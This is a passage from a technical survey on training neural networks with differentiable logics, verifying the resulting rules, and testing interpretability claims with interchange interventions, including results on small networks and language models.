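For QLL, the proved share is a lower limit and the search result is an upper limit, so the true share probably lies between 46% and 68%. The proved share also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. When pixels could change by only half as much, the verifier proved the rule for 88.2% of images with QLL and still proved it for none with the fuzzy logics.

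### Why the fuzzy search missed the violations

Suppose the correct digit has a truth value of 0.7 and its closest rival has 0.2. In the fuzzy logics, "the correct digit scores at least as high" is an R-implication, whose gradient is zero once the rule holds. The search then has no direction to follow, even if a slight change to the pixels would reverse the order. Training uses the same kind of search to find difficult images, so the network also gets few violations to learn from.

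An S-implication such as Reichenbach would keep a gradient here, but it would not express the comparison, because it is fully true only when the rival is at 0 or the correct digit is at 1.

QLL uses penalties and counts a statement as true if its penalty is at most 0. Its AND and OR for penalties a and b are:

- a AND b = (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- a OR b = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

QLL approximates max and min with smooth functions, both versions of log-sum-exp, which is common in machine learning. The penalty for "if a then c" is c − a, which does not become constant when the rule holds.

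For example, suppose the correct digit scores 5 and two rivals score 4 and 2. The penalties for the two comparisons are 4 − 5 = −1 and 2 − 5 = −3, so both comparisons are true. With p = 1, their conjunction has a penalty of about −0.87. The derivative of AND with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)), which gives 0.88 for the stronger rival and 0.12 for the weaker one. The search therefore mostly raises the stronger rival's score, although the rule still holds. Every conjunct keeps some influence, which is the shadow-lifting property, but this influence can be tiny. With p = 5, the weaker rival's derivative is about 0.00005.

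A gradient that remains after a constraint is satisfied is not enough by itself, since STL also has one and the verifier proved none of its images. Flinkow and colleagues point out that STL's gradient often differs in direction from that of the exact maximum, while QLL's follows it more closely. They could not determine how much of QLL's advantage comes from its unbounded scale and how much from its connectives.

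### Other rules and the limits of the results

The next table gives the percentage of images for which the verifier proved each of four other rules, with STL and QLL at setting 5. The dice rules concern photographs of a die, which can never show two opposite faces at once. Flinkow and colleagues did not test the fuzzy logics on the other two rules.

| Rule | No rule | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | STL | QLL |
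|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit scores above a fixed threshold | 2.0 | – | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| No confusion of clothing with footwear | 19.0 | – | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Dice: never both opposite faces | 12.4 | 11.8–12.9 | 13.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Dice: exactly one of each opposite pair | 6.2 | 2.9–5.9 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

The threshold rule contains no AND or OR, and STL and QLL tie on it. DL2 uses the same comparison, but its penalty stops at 0, so this row isolates the benefit of a scale that continues below 0. On the rule against both opposite faces, networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz had exactly the same average accuracy and proof rates as networks trained without the rule, so the rule probably never changed their weights.

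The paper's summary gives 97.4% for QLL on the clothing rule, from networks trained with p = 1, instead of the 87.2% from networks trained with p = 5. For STL, it gives the best result, 28.4%, at setting 1. It also reports that QLL reached 23.2% on the robustness rule for Fashion-MNIST.

Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, and they did not tune the settings separately for each logic. The networks have only a few small layers, and the dice test set has only 68 images. The verifier had 30 seconds per image, which left 30% of the QLL cases in the main test undecided. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with under four for training.

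They also have no bound linking the loss to whether the rule holds. For a rule made only of ANDs, a QLL penalty of at most 0 guarantees that the rule holds on the image tested, because the soft AND is never below the largest penalty. But a search cannot prove that the penalty never exceeds 0 for any permitted change to the image, so a verifier is still needed.

Training and verification should also use the same rule. Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, translates one specification into both a training loss and a query for the verifier. Affeldt and colleagues recommend tools like Vehicle because manual translation can cause major discrepancies.

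A proof still covers only what the specification describes, which here is small changes to particular test images that people labeled with the correct digits. To verify that a car always stops for pedestrians, a developer may have to rely on the network's own "pedestrian" output instead of labels from people. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that the proof is then untrustworthy if that output does not detect pedestrians.

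### Interchange interventions

A network can also produce the right outputs for reasons that differ from its labels. To check for this with an interchange intervention, the tester runs the network on two inputs, replaces a unit's value in one run with its value from the other, and lets the rest of the network finish the calculation. If the unit's label is faithful, it predicts the new output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) traces the technique to work published in 2020.

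In the car example, a unit labelled AND combines r ("red light") and p ("pedestrian"). To test the label, we can copy the value of p from a run on a picture with a pedestrian into a run on an empty street with a green light. The car should still drive on if the unit computes AND, but it stops if the unit computes OR.

The same method can test atom labels if we choose the pictures well. Suppose r is labelled "red light" but actually detects brake lights. We copy r from a picture with a red light and no brake lights into a picture with a pedestrian, a green light and no brake lights. If r detected red lights, the car would stop, but r stays low and the car drives on. Copying r from a picture with both a red light and brake lights would have hidden the error.

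Researchers summarise such tests with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. The copied values come from real inputs, so the test avoids activations the network would never produce by itself.

### Several incompatible readings can pass

More than one reading of a network can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations and test each one.

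The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits. On average, each circuit's units could be labeled with logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, counting labelings that differ only by swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 as the same.

They then searched for units that could carry out the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to assign steps to units with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even this stricter test did not establish which algorithm the network uses or which units carry it out.

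Logically equivalent readings can lead to different expectations about a network's units. For example, XOR can be read as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Someone who believes the first reading expects to find a unit for "both", and expects the network to answer "true" for two true inputs if an engineer switches that unit off. The second reading gives no reason to expect a unit for "both".

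The number of readings grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 labelled circuits with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one reading either.

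Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an overseer, as long as the tests include the kinds of changes the overseer plans to make. The researchers acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show that it does.

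The freedom to choose where a value is stored creates another problem. Networks often spread a concept over many units, so researchers apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new numbers. They then swap some of these numbers between inputs and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A sufficiently complex map can then use this information to compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that make the network output it.

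Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and the candidate algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

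Linear maps gave a more sensible result, since their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress during training. Testing on new inputs also helped, because the complex map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that interventions are uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information, and that researchers have no principled way to choose how complex the map may be.

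Networks built from logical units, such as Logical Neural Networks and hardened gate networks, have an advantage because their design specifies which label each unit has and which values count as true. The tester therefore doesn't have to fit a mapping. If a formula is fitted after training, the developer should fix these choices before the test. Otherwise, a perfect score may reflect the flexibility of the mapping rather than what the network computes.

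### Tests on language models

Intervention tests also work on much larger models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that a certain number of attention heads, which move information between words, is enough to carry the answer to a task. The tests covered seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A set of heads passes if replacing its outputs with those from another prompt changes the model's answer as predicted in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

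They recorded each claim, and how much testing they expected it to need, before testing it on newly drawn prompts. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The results also show that models with similar accuracy can use different mechanisms. Three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three.

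Testers often try a fixed batch of prompts and accept a claim if the observed success rate is above a threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. He et al. instead add up the evidence after each intervention and accept a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the error rate below 5%. Their method accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

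The closer the true success rate is to the threshold, the more interventions are needed. The average number is provably at least log(1/α)/D, where α is the permitted error rate and D is the information that one intervention gives against the closest case in which the claim is false. Suppose a unit labelled AND behaves as predicted in 95% of swaps, and we want to show that the rate exceeds 90% with α = 0.05. Then D is about 0.0167, so we need at least 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, we need at least 5,200.

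These claims are about where a model carries information, not which connective a component computes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a logical reading. It sorts the connections in language-model circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, and compares how well different discovery methods recover them. Some methods find complete AND gates, while others find complete OR gates but only part of an AND gate or none of it. The paper checks these predictions on a one-layer toy transformer built to contain the gates. The gates a reader sees can therefore depend on the discovery method.

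Oskin's much smaller language model has fuzzy connectives by design, but few of the inputs to those connectives have a clear name. None of this work shows that a fuzzy-logic reading of a large language model is faithful or tests such a reading as a safety monitor.

### Noticing a failure during use

In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues suggested as future work that a system could also use its rules after training to check its own predictions. Separate code could compute the truth value of the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop" for every camera image and raise an alarm when that value is low.

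Whether the alarm goes off would depend on where the value for "pedestrian" comes from. If the network misses a pedestrian and outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "stop", the Reichenbach implication gives the rule a value of 0.9, so the alarm does not go off. If an independent detector gives 0.95 for "pedestrian", the rule's value falls to 0.05 and the overseer learns of the failure. The detector has to be accurate and make different mistakes from the network, and developers would need labelled images to check both.
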